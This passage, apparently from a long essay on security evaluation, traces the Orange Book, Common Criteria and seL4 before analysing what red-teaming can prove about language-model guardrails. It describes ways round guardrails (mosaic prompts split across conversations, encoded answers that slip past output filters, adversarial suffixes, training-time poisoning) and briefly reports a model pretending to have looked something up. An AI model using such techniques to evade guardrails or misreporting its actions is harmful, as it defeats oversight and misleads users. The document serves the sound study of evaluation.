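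Digital Equipment's kernel for its VAX computers is a more revealing case, because the technology seems to have worked. The company conceived the project in 1981, had a prototype running by 1984, and began full trials with outside users in late 1989. Its engineers were confident that the kernel could earn an A1 rating, although they never completed the formal specification. Digital cancelled the project in 1990 because it did not expect to sell enough copies. By then the kernel ran on ageing hardware and lacked support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting office computers. It was a time-sharing system, while customers were moving to individual workstations, and export controls would have made it hard to sell even to NATO allies.

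The manager who cancelled the project was Steven Lipner, later the historian of the Orange Book. Other evidence supports his view that there was no market, which might otherwise seem self-serving. SCOMP sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell considered a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 per cent over B3. Government agencies issued requests that implied strong security and then waived the requirement. Schaefer could not persuade even the evaluation centre's own director, or most of its office chiefs, to use products from its approved list.

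Evaluation added to the delay. When the Orange Book did not settle a question about a product, the evaluators had to agree on an interpretation, which took weeks to years and tended to add new requirements. Some manufacturers dropped products because the hardware had become obsolete in the meantime. Blacker went through five years of detailed evaluation before it received its A1 rating in 1991.

The government eventually lowered its aims. A 1987 policy, promoted as "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Evaluations increased, but mainly in the classes with the least demanding evidence requirements. Few customers outside the armed services wanted the strict rules on reading and writing, and a message system based on Bell and LaPadula's model had proved almost unusable even in a military trial. Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more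 harm than good on the whole, though he credits it with making manufacturers pay attention to security and perhaps with spreading the basic access controls that are now common.

### What the proofs left out

Even with more money and better tools, an A1 system could still have leaked information through covert channels, which are ways of passing information that the policy model does not represent. MacKenzie and Pottinger give an example in which a top-secret program and an unclassified program both have access to the same unclassified file. Like most systems with many users, this one prevents anyone from changing a file while someone else is reading it. The two programs can therefore communicate without breaking any rule. The top-secret program sends a one by reading the file and a zero by leaving it alone, and the unclassified program receives the message by checking whether its own attempts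 to write to the file succeed.

Programs can also signal through timing, for example by how long they keep the processor busy. These channels are a by-product of sharing a machine and usually carry information slowly. Developers found that closing them all made systems too slow for legitimate users, so the Orange Book required manufacturers to search for covert channels and estimate how much information each could carry, but not to eliminate them.

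Some useful programs also had to break the rules. The program that manages a printer, for instance, has to read top-secret files and send unclassified ones to an unclassified queue, which counts as writing down. Designers exempted such programs as "trusted subjects" and had to establish separately that each deserved the trust. Partly because of covert channels, researchers stopped calling their systems secure and began calling them trusted.

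### The Common Criteria and attack potential

Other countries had meanwhile set up their own schemes, and a manufacturer might have to have the same product evaluated in both America and Europe. The Common Criteria, an international standard, replaced these schemes from 1999. It also separated what a product does from the level of assurance that it does so. The Orange Book had tied the two together, so a simple device with a very thorough proof had no suitable class. Schaefer still prefers the older scheme, because buyers could understand seven fixed classes but have trouble comparing products that each meet a different set of requirements.

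The Common Criteria grade resistance to attack more explicitly than the Orange Book, which had used phrases such as "relatively resistant". Evaluators estimate the attack potential an attacker would need to succeed. Under version 3.1 of the evaluators' manual, the Common Evaluation Methodology, they award points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment that an attack requires. An attack that takes a day or less scores 0 points for time, and one that takes more than six months scores 19. A total below 10 counts as basic, 10 to 13 as enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 as moderate and 20 to 24 as high.

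Suppose the easiest attack on a product takes an expert (6 points) three weeks (4 points), with easy access to the product (1 point), public information (0 points) and ordinary equipment (0 points), for a total of 11. The product resists attackers with basic potential but not enhanced-basic potential, so it fails at the fourth of the standard's seven assurance levels. The top two levels require resistance to attackers with high potential, and the seventh also requires formal proof about the design.

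This is a claim of adequacy against an attacker with stated resources. It improves on reporting that a test team failed, because readers can see what sort of attacker the evaluators had in mind. But evaluators can only score attacks they know about or can imagine. If they miss an easier one, the rating will be too high, and they can't detect the error from the calculation.

In the late 1990s independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial products, and Lipner reports that evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. He doesn't separate the results by class, but most evaluations under the older scheme had been at C2 or B1. His finding is therefore strong evidence against modest levels of evaluation, but not much evidence about systems with proved designs. In 2014 the American branch of the Common Criteria decided that broad evaluations of operating systems did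 not provide enough security to justify their cost, and limited itself to testing specific features.

### Who chooses the evaluator, and what the evaluator examines

Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), of the University of Cambridge, compared later certification with the 1970 Ware report's recommendations. (This is Ross Anderson, not the James Anderson of the 1972 panel.) The report called for inspection by experts acting for the authority responsible for the system. Orange Book evaluations followed this advice and were carried out by government staff. Under the Common Criteria and FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic equipment, the manufacturer instead chooses a commercial laboratory to do the evaluation.

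A manufacturer has reason to choose a laboratory that asks few questions and finishes quickly. The schemes try to counteract this by having a government body license the laboratories and issue the certificates, but that body relies mainly on the laboratory's report. Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case in which a laboratory had lost its licence, and they report that laboratories with high standards complained of losing business. This suggests that the main threat against lax laboratories, the loss of their licence, had little force, though it doesn't prove that evaluations were lax.

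Their clearest example is a terminal on which shoppers enter their bank card PINs. The applicable specification required such terminals to detect or withstand an added device that captured PINs. Sellers advertised the Ingenico i3300 as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation, but it was easy to tamper with, and criminals did so. The researchers could not find out which laboratory had evaluated it, and their request for the report was refused. They later learned that a licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal without involving any government body that could issue a certificate. The British payments industry's association described such terminals as "evaluated" but not "certified", a distinction few buyers were likely to notice.

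An honest and thorough evaluation can also examine the wrong thing. The IBM 4758, a device that banks used to store cryptographic keys, received the highest FIPS 140 rating for its defences against physical tampering. But researchers found a way to extract its keys through the software that banks ran on it, without breaching those defences. The evaluation had covered the hardware and the basic software but not the program that enforced the rules banks cared about. The certificate was accurate about what the evaluators had examined, but it was of little use to a bank that wanted to know whether its keys were safe.

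The Ware report warned about combining certified and uncertified parts. It also called for each system to be certified again where it was installed and as circumstances changed, but later standards mostly certified a design once. The consequences can fall on people who had no part in choosing the evaluator. Murdoch and colleagues describe banks that cited certification in disputes with customers who reported fraud. The banks often did not disclose the evaluation reports, so a customer's own expert could not check what the evaluation had covered.

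### The seL4 proof

In 2009, a quarter of a century after the Orange Book's class A2 was abandoned, Gerwin Klein and colleagues, working mainly at the Australian research institute NICTA, published a proof about the code of a complete operating-system kernel in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*. The seL4 kernel provides only basic services, such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs, and leaves files and most device control to ordinary programs outside it. It had about 8,700 lines in the programming language C and 600 in assembler, which is closer to the machine's own instructions.

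Klein's team wrote an abstract specification of everything the kernel should do and proved, with a computer checking each step, that the C code never does anything else. So if the proof's assumptions hold, no input can make that code crash or perform an unsafe operation.

Writing the kernel took about two person-years. The proof took about 20, of which about 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Even counting only the 11, the team verified about three lines of C per working day, no faster than the specialists of the 1980s, though the two proofs may not have been equally difficult.

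The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware worked as described, that the assembler code was correct, and that the compiler, which turns C into machine instructions, made no mistakes. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. A 2013 proof showed that a suitably configured seL4 prevents information from flowing where it should not, but it did not cover timing channels. That omission became important in 2018, when researchers disclosed the Spectre flaws, which let programs extract secrets by measuring how long processor operations take. Spectre exploited hardware behaviour that the proof did not describe, rather than a mistake in the proof.

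The critics of penetrate and patch were therefore right that analysis could establish something testing could not. It established that one precisely stated property of about ten thousand lines of code held for every input, but only under assumptions that an attacker could still violate. The analysis cost roughly ten times as much as writing the code, and few manufacturers paid for anything like it. A generation after the Orange Book, Schaefer described commercial systems with millions of lines of highly privileged code, whose makers kept issuing urgent security patches several megabytes long.

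## Why a failed attack does not show that no attack exists

The seL4 proof covers every input the kernel could receive, while a red-team exercise covers only the prompts that the testers happened to send. The critics of the 1970s thought this difference was fatal to any claim of security based on failed break-ins. Applied to guardrails, their argument has three premises:

1. Guardrails have absolute adequacy only if no input gets past them.
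2. A test tries only some of the possible inputs.
3. Nothing that anyone knows about the system guarantees that the untested inputs will turn out like the tested ones.

If all three premises are true, a clean result does not establish absolute adequacy, no matter how long the test lasted or how skilled the testers were. The best-known version of the argument leaves out the last premise, and without it the conclusion doesn't follow.

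### Dijkstra's remark

That version comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. In a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, he argued that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs but never to show their absence". His example was a computer at his university that multiplied pairs of 27-bit numbers. There are $2^{54}$ such multiplications and the machine did $2^{14}$ a second, so trying them all would take $2^{40}$ seconds, or about 30,000 years. Any sample small enough to run would miss whole classes of critical cases.

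Dijkstra wrote that testing is the only option "as long as we regard the mechanism as a black box", but that someone who studies its internal structure may be able to show that if certain cases work, all the others must too. He repeated the point in *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970), where he hoped that reasoning about well-structured programs would eventually reduce the number of necessary tests to zero. His remark about testing was part of his argument for writing programs that people can reason about.

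In *About Penetration Testing*, the security researcher Matt Bishop (2007) applied the same idea to break-ins. He warned testers and their sponsors not to treat a failure to find flaws as a sign that the system is secure. At most, he says, testers can conclude that the specific flaws they looked for and did not find are absent, which gives some idea of how good the design is.

Even this may overstate what testing can show about guardrails. The Michigan students could often settle whether a suspected flaw was real by reading the code. If a red team suspects that a certain kind of disguise will get requests past a classifier, fifty failed attempts don't rule out the flaw, because the disguise may still work on the fifty-first request.

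Herley (2016) also argues, in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, that a single break refutes the claim that a set of protections is sufficient, but no observation can refute the claim that a particular protection is necessary. Refuting that claim would require observing that a system without the protection is secure. Red teaming can therefore show developers that they need more guardrails, but it can't by itself show that they could safely remove one.

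### A lock, a short program and a language model

Every possible input matters, even though most will never be tried. Dijkstra noted that his machine would perform only a negligible fraction of the possible multiplications in its lifetime. He still wanted all of them to be right, because programmers write instructions for variables without knowing which values those variables will take. Security gives a stronger reason to care about every input, because attackers look for the ones that fail. An attacker may trigger on every attempt a failure that ordinary users would meet once in a billion prompts.

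A test can try every input when there are few enough of them, so the premise that it tries only some does not always hold. A lock with a four-digit code has 10,000 possible codes, and someone who spends five seconds on each can try them all in about 14 hours. If only the owner's code opens the lock, the tester has shown that no other code does. The programmer Hillel Wayne points out in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that Dijkstra knew about this exception.

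Even here, the result applies only to codes, not to bolt cutters. It also depends on the lock behaving the same way each time. Trying every prompt on a chatbot once would not rule out a successful attack, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random and may answer a prompt they refused the first time.

A program can be testable even if it has far too many inputs to try them all. One of Dijkstra's example programs replaces a number with its absolute value by reversing the sign of negative numbers and leaving all others unchanged. Testing −5 and 7 is enough if we can also prove that the program treats every other number in the same way as one of these two. Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved more generally that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. Their theorem is useful only if someone can show that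 the test is reliable.

Many computers store small whole numbers in a format that runs from −128 to 127, so −128 has no positive counterpart. A program that turns negative numbers into positive ones in this format works for every negative number except −128, and a tester who tried −5 would have found no error.

So the argument assumes that we have no reason to extend the result to untested inputs. When people do have such a reason, a small test can support a very broad claim. Engineers make such inferences all the time. For example, if a beam holds ten tonnes, they can infer that it will also hold nine.

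Nobody has a comparable rule for language models. Even if prompts were limited to 20 words from a list of 1,000, there would be 10<sup>60</sup> of them. People can group prompts by meaning, but testing one prompt from each group isn't enough, because a model may refuse one wording of a request and answer another. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, cite work from 2023 in which an automated search found text that, when added to prompts, made a range of models give unsafe answers to requests they had refused. Most of the attacks that still worked against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in the comparison of the two models were adaptive, which also suggests that wording matters, since an attacker would gain little from revising a prompt if it didn't.

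Anyone can read the two branches of the absolute-value program, but nobody can tell from the billions of numbers set during a language model's training which prompts the model will treat alike. Spelda and Stritecky compare the problem with ordinary software, where each yes-or-no decision can double the number of paths through a program, so 30 decisions can give over a billion paths. A verdict on the whole program based on a sample of paths is therefore a prediction, and it depends on an assumption about how errors are distributed. The prediction can be reasonable, and a larger sample can strengthen it, but it doesn't rule out a rare failure.

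With some guardrails, analysts can generalise from tested to untested inputs. If a company's server rejects every request from an unverified account before it reaches the model, the wording of the request makes no difference, and analysts can examine the server's code like any other program. The argument that a failed attack does not rule out a successful one is strongest for refusal training and classifiers, because their behaviour depends on the wording.

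### Vassilev's theorem

The argument so far leaves open whether a break exists, but some researchers have tried to prove that one always does. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed theorems about the limits of AI and concluded that those based on deduction rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security. They also found that some theorems have implicit assumptions that limit their use.

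The result with official backing comes from Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), who published it in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. In NIST's press release, he summarised it as proof that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts".

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) assumes that the AI system works by computation, has unlimited computing power and accepts prompts of any length. A policy marks some prompts as unacceptable. The guardrails act as a checker that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because anyone can lengthen one with harmless words.

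The proof adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974:

1. Choose a number $n$. For any unacceptable prompt $x$, consider the statement "every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$".
2. Only finitely many programs have length $n$ or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
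3. Write a program that searches through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first. When the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some $x$, the program outputs $x$ and stops.
4. The number $n$ appears only once in this program and takes up about $\log_2 n$ bits. The rest has some fixed length $c$, so for large enough $n$ the whole program is shorter than $n$:

$$c + \log_2 n < n$$

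5. If the program ever stopped, it would be a program shorter than $n$ that outputs $x$, although the checker had just verified that no such program exists. It therefore never stops, which means that the checker never accepts a proof of any of these true statements.

This establishes that the checker cannot verify some truths. It does not follow that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, as Vassilev concludes. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of the programs that output $x$, and no guardrail has to determine that length. A guardrail has to determine whether $x$ is unacceptable, and the proof assumes that it is, because it draws $x$ from the set of prompts that the policy already blocks.

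A guardrail that refuses everything is a finite rule, and the theorem applies to it as much as to any other guardrail. No prompt gets past it, so the theorem can't imply that every guardrail lets something through. Refusing everything would make the model useless. To exclude this case, a correct impossibility result has to include some requirement that the model be useful, and Vassilev's proof contains none.

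### What a useful guardrail cannot do

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) derives a better-supported result from Rice's theorem (1953). By that theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Users can put programs in their prompts and ask for programs in the answers, so no guardrail can correctly classify all of these as harmful or harmless. A guardrail that always reaches a verdict must allow some harmful programs or block some harmless ones.

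Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studied a gatekeeper that reads a program's code and decides whether it may run. One example program searches for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still unproven in November 2026, when Pérez-Acle wrote. It could pass every time-limited test that has been run and still be unsafe. In general, running a program for long enough will reveal whether it breaks the rule if it ever does, but no method can clear every safe program without also clearing some unsafe ones. The developer can choose whether the gatekeeper blocks some safe programs or allows some unsafe ones.

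A cautious gatekeeper can refuse the Goldbach program. Pérez-Acle proved that any rulebook that never approves an unsafe program must leave out infinitely many safe ones, which makes it less useful but not less secure. Instead of judging every program correctly, the gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, and such a list exists for some sets of obligations. Anthropic's safety margin similarly gives up some usefulness for security by blocking some requests that are probably harmless, but without a proof that nothing harmful gets through.

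### Prompts of finite length

Real prompts and computers are finite, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to them. Vassilev offers a second theorem for models with a limit on prompt length. In one of the proof's two cases, short programs can output every unacceptable prompt, so the statement about program length is false for all of these prompts. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied in this case, although the checker has not missed any true statement.

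In the other case, the argument fails if the checker is too large. The search program contains the checker, but it has to be shorter than any program that outputs the prompt it is looking for. A prompt of a million tokens (the word fragments that models process) is about 32 million bits long at Vassilev's average of four characters per token, and a program that quotes it is hardly longer. A classifier with a billion parameters takes billions of bits to write down. With a checker of that size, the argument doesn't work for any prompt the model can accept.

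Pérez-Acle deals with finiteness more successfully. If programs may run for at most $T$ steps, a gatekeeper can settle any case by running the program for $T$ steps. But a gatekeeper that is always right must take close to $T$ steps on some programs. The proof uses a program that runs the gatekeeper on itself and then does the opposite of the verdict, so any verdict that leaves the program time to do this is wrong. A computer with $m$ bits of memory has $2^m$ possible states, and checking them all soon becomes impossible in practice as $m$ grows. Finite length makes complete testing possible in principle, as with the lock, but that is little help to an evaluator who has a few weeks.

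These are worst-case results. In Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs, short tests were usually right, and they failed reliably only on programs built to defeat the gatekeeper. That limits what the theorems imply about ordinary use, but attackers do build inputs to defeat the gatekeeper.

### Harmful results from harmless answers

Glukhov and colleagues also give two arguments that hold for prompts and answers of limited length. The first is about a filter that checks only the model's answers. Suppose the model can encode an answer in any code the user specifies, and the filter has no information about which codes the user can reverse. Then any harmless text might be a forbidden one in coded form, so a filter that has to block forbidden texts in every form must allow either every text or none.

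Those are demanding assumptions. Glukhov and colleagues say the result does not cover filters that assess the prompt and the answer together, and that they did not consider methods that use the model's internal activity, as Anthropic's probes do.

Glukhov and colleagues' second argument, which is harder to answer, is that a user can split a harmful task into harmless parts, ask for each part in a separate conversation, and put the answers together. They call this a mosaic prompt, and illustrate it with malware whose components all have ordinary uses. The guardrails are right to allow each answer on its own, so a better classifier of single answers would not help. In the extreme case, a model that can give only two answers might still reveal a forbidden text one bit at a time, much as a program can leak secrets through a covert channel.

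Mosaic prompts also mean that a test has to cover combinations of answers. A red team that scores each answer separately can report no failures even though the answers are dangerous together. Checking combinations is much more work, since the 6,500 requests in the Trajectory Labs exercise form about 21 million pairs, not counting groups of three or more.

However, the attacker has to know how the parts fit together. A model that will print any letter of the alphabet could in principle spell out a dangerous recipe, but only for someone who already knows the recipe. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that the practical risk has to be judged case by case. Mosaic prompts probably help an attacker most when the parts are hard to make and the way to combine them is well known.

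As a defence, developers can look for patterns across conversations, as Anthropic does, although an attacker can spread the requests over several accounts or several companies' models. Glukhov and colleagues describe a much stricter option, in which users can choose only from approved prompts and receive only approved answers. The provider could then, in principle, check every combination, but this would turn the model into a large lookup table.

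### A break that exists and a break that someone can find

Even if a break certainly exists, it may not matter. Cryptographers have long relied on systems that must have breaks, such as hash functions. A hash function turns an input of almost any length into a short string of fixed length, which people use as a fingerprint for the input. At least two inputs must share a fingerprint because there are more possible inputs than fingerprints, a standard argument given in lecture slides by the cryptographer Mihir Bellare. Such a pair is called a collision, and collisions are hard to find in a good hash function.

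Rogaway (2006), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, points out that an efficient program for producing a collision always exists, although people may be unable to write it down. The program could have the two colliding inputs stored inside it. The blog post *A footnote on collision-resistance* explains that when cryptographers call a hash function collision-resistant, they mean that, as far as anyone can tell, no one knows such a program.

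Guardrails could be adequate in the same sense. Vassilev notes that his proof does not show attackers how to find a jailbreak, and in the NIST release he says defenders should aim to make new exploits cost more than attackers can afford. He recommends constant red teaming, frequent updates, and preparations to limit the damage when an attack succeeds, which is sensible advice whether or not the theorem supports it. This approach resembles penetrate and patch, but it does not assume that the patched system is secure.

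The comparison with hash functions is too favourable to guardrails. Everyone agrees on what counts as a collision, and anyone who has one can demonstrate it at once. Rogaway proves theorems that turn any successful attack on a larger system into an explicit way of finding a collision. The failure of many experts to solve that one precise problem therefore supports confidence in all the systems built on it. Guardrails have no comparable foundation. Developers revise them every few months, people disagree about which answers count as breaks, and testers keep finding new ones.

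A break can also be hard for testers to find but easy for a particular attacker. Spelda and Stritecky mention models that someone poisoned during training, which will misbehave whatever testing found before release. The planted trapdoor of the 1970s posed the same problem.

Red teaming therefore cannot establish absolute adequacy, which is probably false for any useful general-purpose model. Bounded adequacy is still a reasonable claim because it concerns only the breaks that certain attackers could find. A clean result supports it only if there is reason to think that the testers searched about as well as those attackers would. Risk adequacy can hold even after attackers have found a break.

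Observation cannot prove that a guardrail will withstand every attack, just as it cannot prove a scientific theory. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos to propose that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories and even mathematical theorems do. On this view, a developer can state a bounded claim, invite people to refute it, and narrow it when they succeed. But unlike a law of physics, a security claim has opponents who profit from keeping a counterexample secret, so it may already be false even if it has survived every published attack.

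## How much evidence a clean red-team result carries

A claim deserves more confidence the harder people have tried and failed to refute it. For simple tests, we can calculate how much more.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to a fraction $p$ of some large population of prompts, and testers draw $n$ prompts from that population at random, each independently of the others. The chance that every answer is harmless is

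$$(1-p)^n$$

If the testers see no harmful answers, they can ask how large $p$ could be before such luck becomes implausible. By convention, "implausible" means a chance below 5 per cent. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in a medical journal in 1983. AdvBench, a widely used public list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to any of them, the rule puts the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers at about 0.57 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A model at that limit would give about 5,700 harmful answers to a million such prompts.

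The 95 per cent means that if the true rate were above 0.57 per cent, fewer than one test in 20 would come out clean. It isn't the probability that the true rate is below 0.57 per cent, which would also depend on what one believed before the test.

The same calculation works for hours of red teaming. If breaks arrive at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$, and the bound is again about $3/T$. Finding no breaks in 1,000 hours is therefore consistent with a rate of up to about 3 per 1,000 hours. If real attackers resemble the testers and spend a total of 100,000 hours, they could find up to about 300. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but 1,000 hours of testing is too little to tell.

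The first universal jailbreak matters most because attackers can reuse and share it. Suppose a developer wants 95 per cent confidence that attackers have at most a 5 per cent chance of finding even one in 100,000 hours. Red teamers would have to work for about 5.8 million hours without finding one, which is some 2,900 years of full-time work for one person.

### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

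The rule of three gives the worst rate that the result leaves plausible. How far the result should change anyone's opinion depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses. Let $H_1$ be that the guardrails are weak, with a harm rate $p_1$, and $H_0$ that they are acceptable, with a lower rate $p_0$. For a clean result on $n$ independent prompts,

$$\Lambda = \frac{P(\text{clean} \mid H_1)}{P(\text{clean} \mid H_0)} = \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n$$

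By Bayes' theorem, the odds after the test that the guardrails are weak equal the odds before it multiplied by $\Lambda$. A ratio of 1 is no evidence, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence that the guardrails are acceptable. A clean result is therefore some evidence of safety whenever weak guardrails would have been more likely to break than acceptable ones. People who call it no evidence are wrong in principle, but in practice the ratio can be so close to 1 that the result is almost no evidence.

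*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates when a clean result is strong evidence. In a test of 520 prompts where acceptable guardrails fail half as often as weak ones, $\Lambda$ is about 0.07 if weak guardrails fail on 1 per cent of prompts. Someone who thought weak and acceptable guardrails equally likely before the test should then lower the probability of weak ones to about 7 per cent. If weak guardrails fail on only 0.1 per cent of prompts, $\Lambda$ is 0.77 and the same person should lower it only to about 44 per cent, because with failures that rare, a clean result is likely whether the guardrails are weak or acceptable.

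Kaur calls the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds, within a fixed budget, the evidential ceiling of a test. For a list of prompts, a clean result on the longest affordable list reaches the ceiling in the direction of safety. If $N$ is the length of that list, $r$ is the acceptable rate as a fraction of the weak one, and $\tau$ is the value that $\Lambda$ has to reach, then no affordable list is long enough when the weak rate is below

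$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N(1-r)}$$

If the test uses 100,000 prompts, the acceptable rate is half the weak one, and a clean result only has to halve the odds, the line is about one in 72,000. Kaur does not claim that the rate of help with biological or chemical weapons falls below the line, because nobody has good measurements of those rates. A stricter judge that also counts borderline answers as harmful would raise the rate and could bring a category back above the line, but the clean result would then be partly about borderline answers.

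How small $\tau$ should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur's example is a regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as a needless delay. This regulator needs $\Lambda$ to be 0.01 or less, which takes 915 prompts if the weak rate is 1 per cent and 92,097 if it is 0.01 per cent.

Kaur also calculates false certification, the chance that a model with a given harm rate produces no harmful answers at all:

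| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. Such suites can test for common harms, but a model that fails once in 10,000 prompts will usually pass them.

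Kaur concludes that, for common harms, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. If weak guardrails fail on 1 per cent of prompts, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence, on a logarithmic scale, as a single harmful answer. But Kaur's formula also implies that a single failure is evidence that the guardrails are acceptable, because weak guardrails would fail about five times in 520 prompts on average, and acceptable ones two or three times. That makes sense for harms that do limited damage each time, but offers little reassurance if one answer, or one reusable jailbreak, is enough for a disaster.

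### Why a campaign counts as one trial

Red-teamers adapt their prompts instead of drawing them at random, so Kaur replaces the harm rate per prompt in the formulas with the probability that a whole attack campaign succeeds. This probability is $q_1$ against weak guardrails and $q_0$ against acceptable ones.

A skilled attacker's failure can be strong evidence that a guardrail is acceptable, but its strength depends on how often the attacker would break acceptable guardrails as well as weak ones. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign would break 90 per cent of weak guardrails and 10 per cent of acceptable ones, so its failure reduces the odds that the guardrail is weak by a factor of nine. If weak guardrails fail on 0.1 per cent of prompts, a list would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide the same evidence. But if the campaign would instead break 85 per cent of acceptable guardrails, its failure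 reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

The other consequence, less welcome to developers, is that an expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each after seeing the result of the last, has run only one trial. The prompts all depend on the same person's knowledge, so they will all fail if the expert never thinks of the approach that would work. A second trial needs another tester who starts without seeing the first one's notes. Kaur thinks evaluators who misuse the formulas in their own favour are most likely to do it by counting the prompts of a campaign as separate trials.

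Suppose that 1,000 clean hours came from 25 independent testers who worked 40 hours each. Counting each tester's week as one trial gives an exact bound of 11 per cent, so as many as one in nine such testers might succeed in a week. The hourly bound of 3 per 1,000 gives the same figure for a 40-hour campaign. Extending the hourly bound to an attacker who spends 400 hours assumes that the four-hundredth hour is no more dangerous than the first, but the campaigns provide no direct evidence about any hour after the fortieth. The Michigan students found flaws faster as their semester went on, so the assumption of a constant rate can be badly wrong.

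Counting attempts instead of hours doesn't help either. If the testers made 100,000 attempts in those 1,000 hours, the rule of three gives a bound of about one break in 33,000 attempts. At 100 attempts an hour, this is the same bound as 3 breaks in 1,000 hours, though it sounds much better.

### Positive controls and planted holes

Kaur's 90 and 10 per cent are illustrative, and an evaluator has to estimate both numbers. To estimate $q_1$, testers need a positive control, which is a model known to be breakable, and they must attack it in the same way as the target. If they fail against the control too, their failure against the target is very weak evidence that the target is robust. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build suitable controls but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

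The unguarded model that CSET suggested including as a control can show that testers can extract a dangerous answer when there are no guardrails. Testing whether they can get past guardrails requires a guarded model with a weakness that someone other than the testers knows about. A developer could create one by leaving a known family of attacks out of a classifier's training data and not telling the testers.

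Suppose five testers attack this control separately and four break it. The estimate of $q_1$ is 80 per cent, but with so few testers the 95 per cent lower bound is only about 34 per cent. If "acceptable" means that no tester of this kind can find a break, $q_0$ is zero and each clean campaign against the real target multiplies the odds of weakness by $1-q_1$, which is 0.2 using the estimate and 0.66 using the lower bound. If "acceptable" allows for occasional breaks, $q_0$ is harder to measure, because measuring it requires guardrails that everyone already agrees are acceptable.

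Rouillard (1994) described a version of this check in computer security. His message to a security mailing list, *Re: Wanted: hackers for tiger team*, discussed organisations that planted holes in their own systems before a tiger team arrived. He thought a competent team should find nearly all the holes. If it found only half, he would seriously doubt its methods or its members' honesty.

A clean result from a team that finds half of the holes planted to test it is still some evidence that the guardrails are adequate. If real holes are as hard to find as planted ones, a system with one real hole has a 50 per cent chance of passing, and a system with two has a 25 per cent chance if the team finds each independently. But real holes may be harder to find, because whoever plants a hole has already thought of it, and the holes that matter may be ones that nobody has thought of.

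In Rouillard's other example, a client hired him to put traps in some known bugs. He saw in his logs that a tester had used one of them, but the bug was missing from the team's report because a team member had been concealing some of his findings. The strength of a clean result therefore depends on the chance that testers both find a break and report it. A bug bounty with modest rewards could have a similar problem if finders gain more by keeping a working jailbreak to themselves than by reporting it.

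Automated searches need controls as well. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, examined about 700,000 responses by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to ordinary ChatGPT users and found no new type of misaligned behaviour. The rule of three would put the rate of any one type below about one in 230,000. Their upper bound is one in 35,000, because they assumed only that their search would detect a behaviour that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten types.

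Even that assumption depends on how good the search is. Williams and colleagues offer one positive control as evidence that the search works. A habit appeared with GPT-5.1 of using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had looked something up, and the search would have found this before release. They call this limited evidence because the habit was fairly common.

### The precedent from aircraft software

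Engineers who worked on aircraft and nuclear plants had run into the same statistical problem by the early 1990s. A common target for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have roughly a 10 per cent chance of one such failure.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, asked how long it would take to confirm such a figure by testing. They started from the chance of at least one failure in $n$ inputs, $1-(1-p)^n$, and converted inputs to hours. If a program receives $K$ inputs an hour for $t$ hours, then

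$$P(\text{failure}) = 1-(1-p)^{Kt} \approx 1-e^{-Ktp}$$

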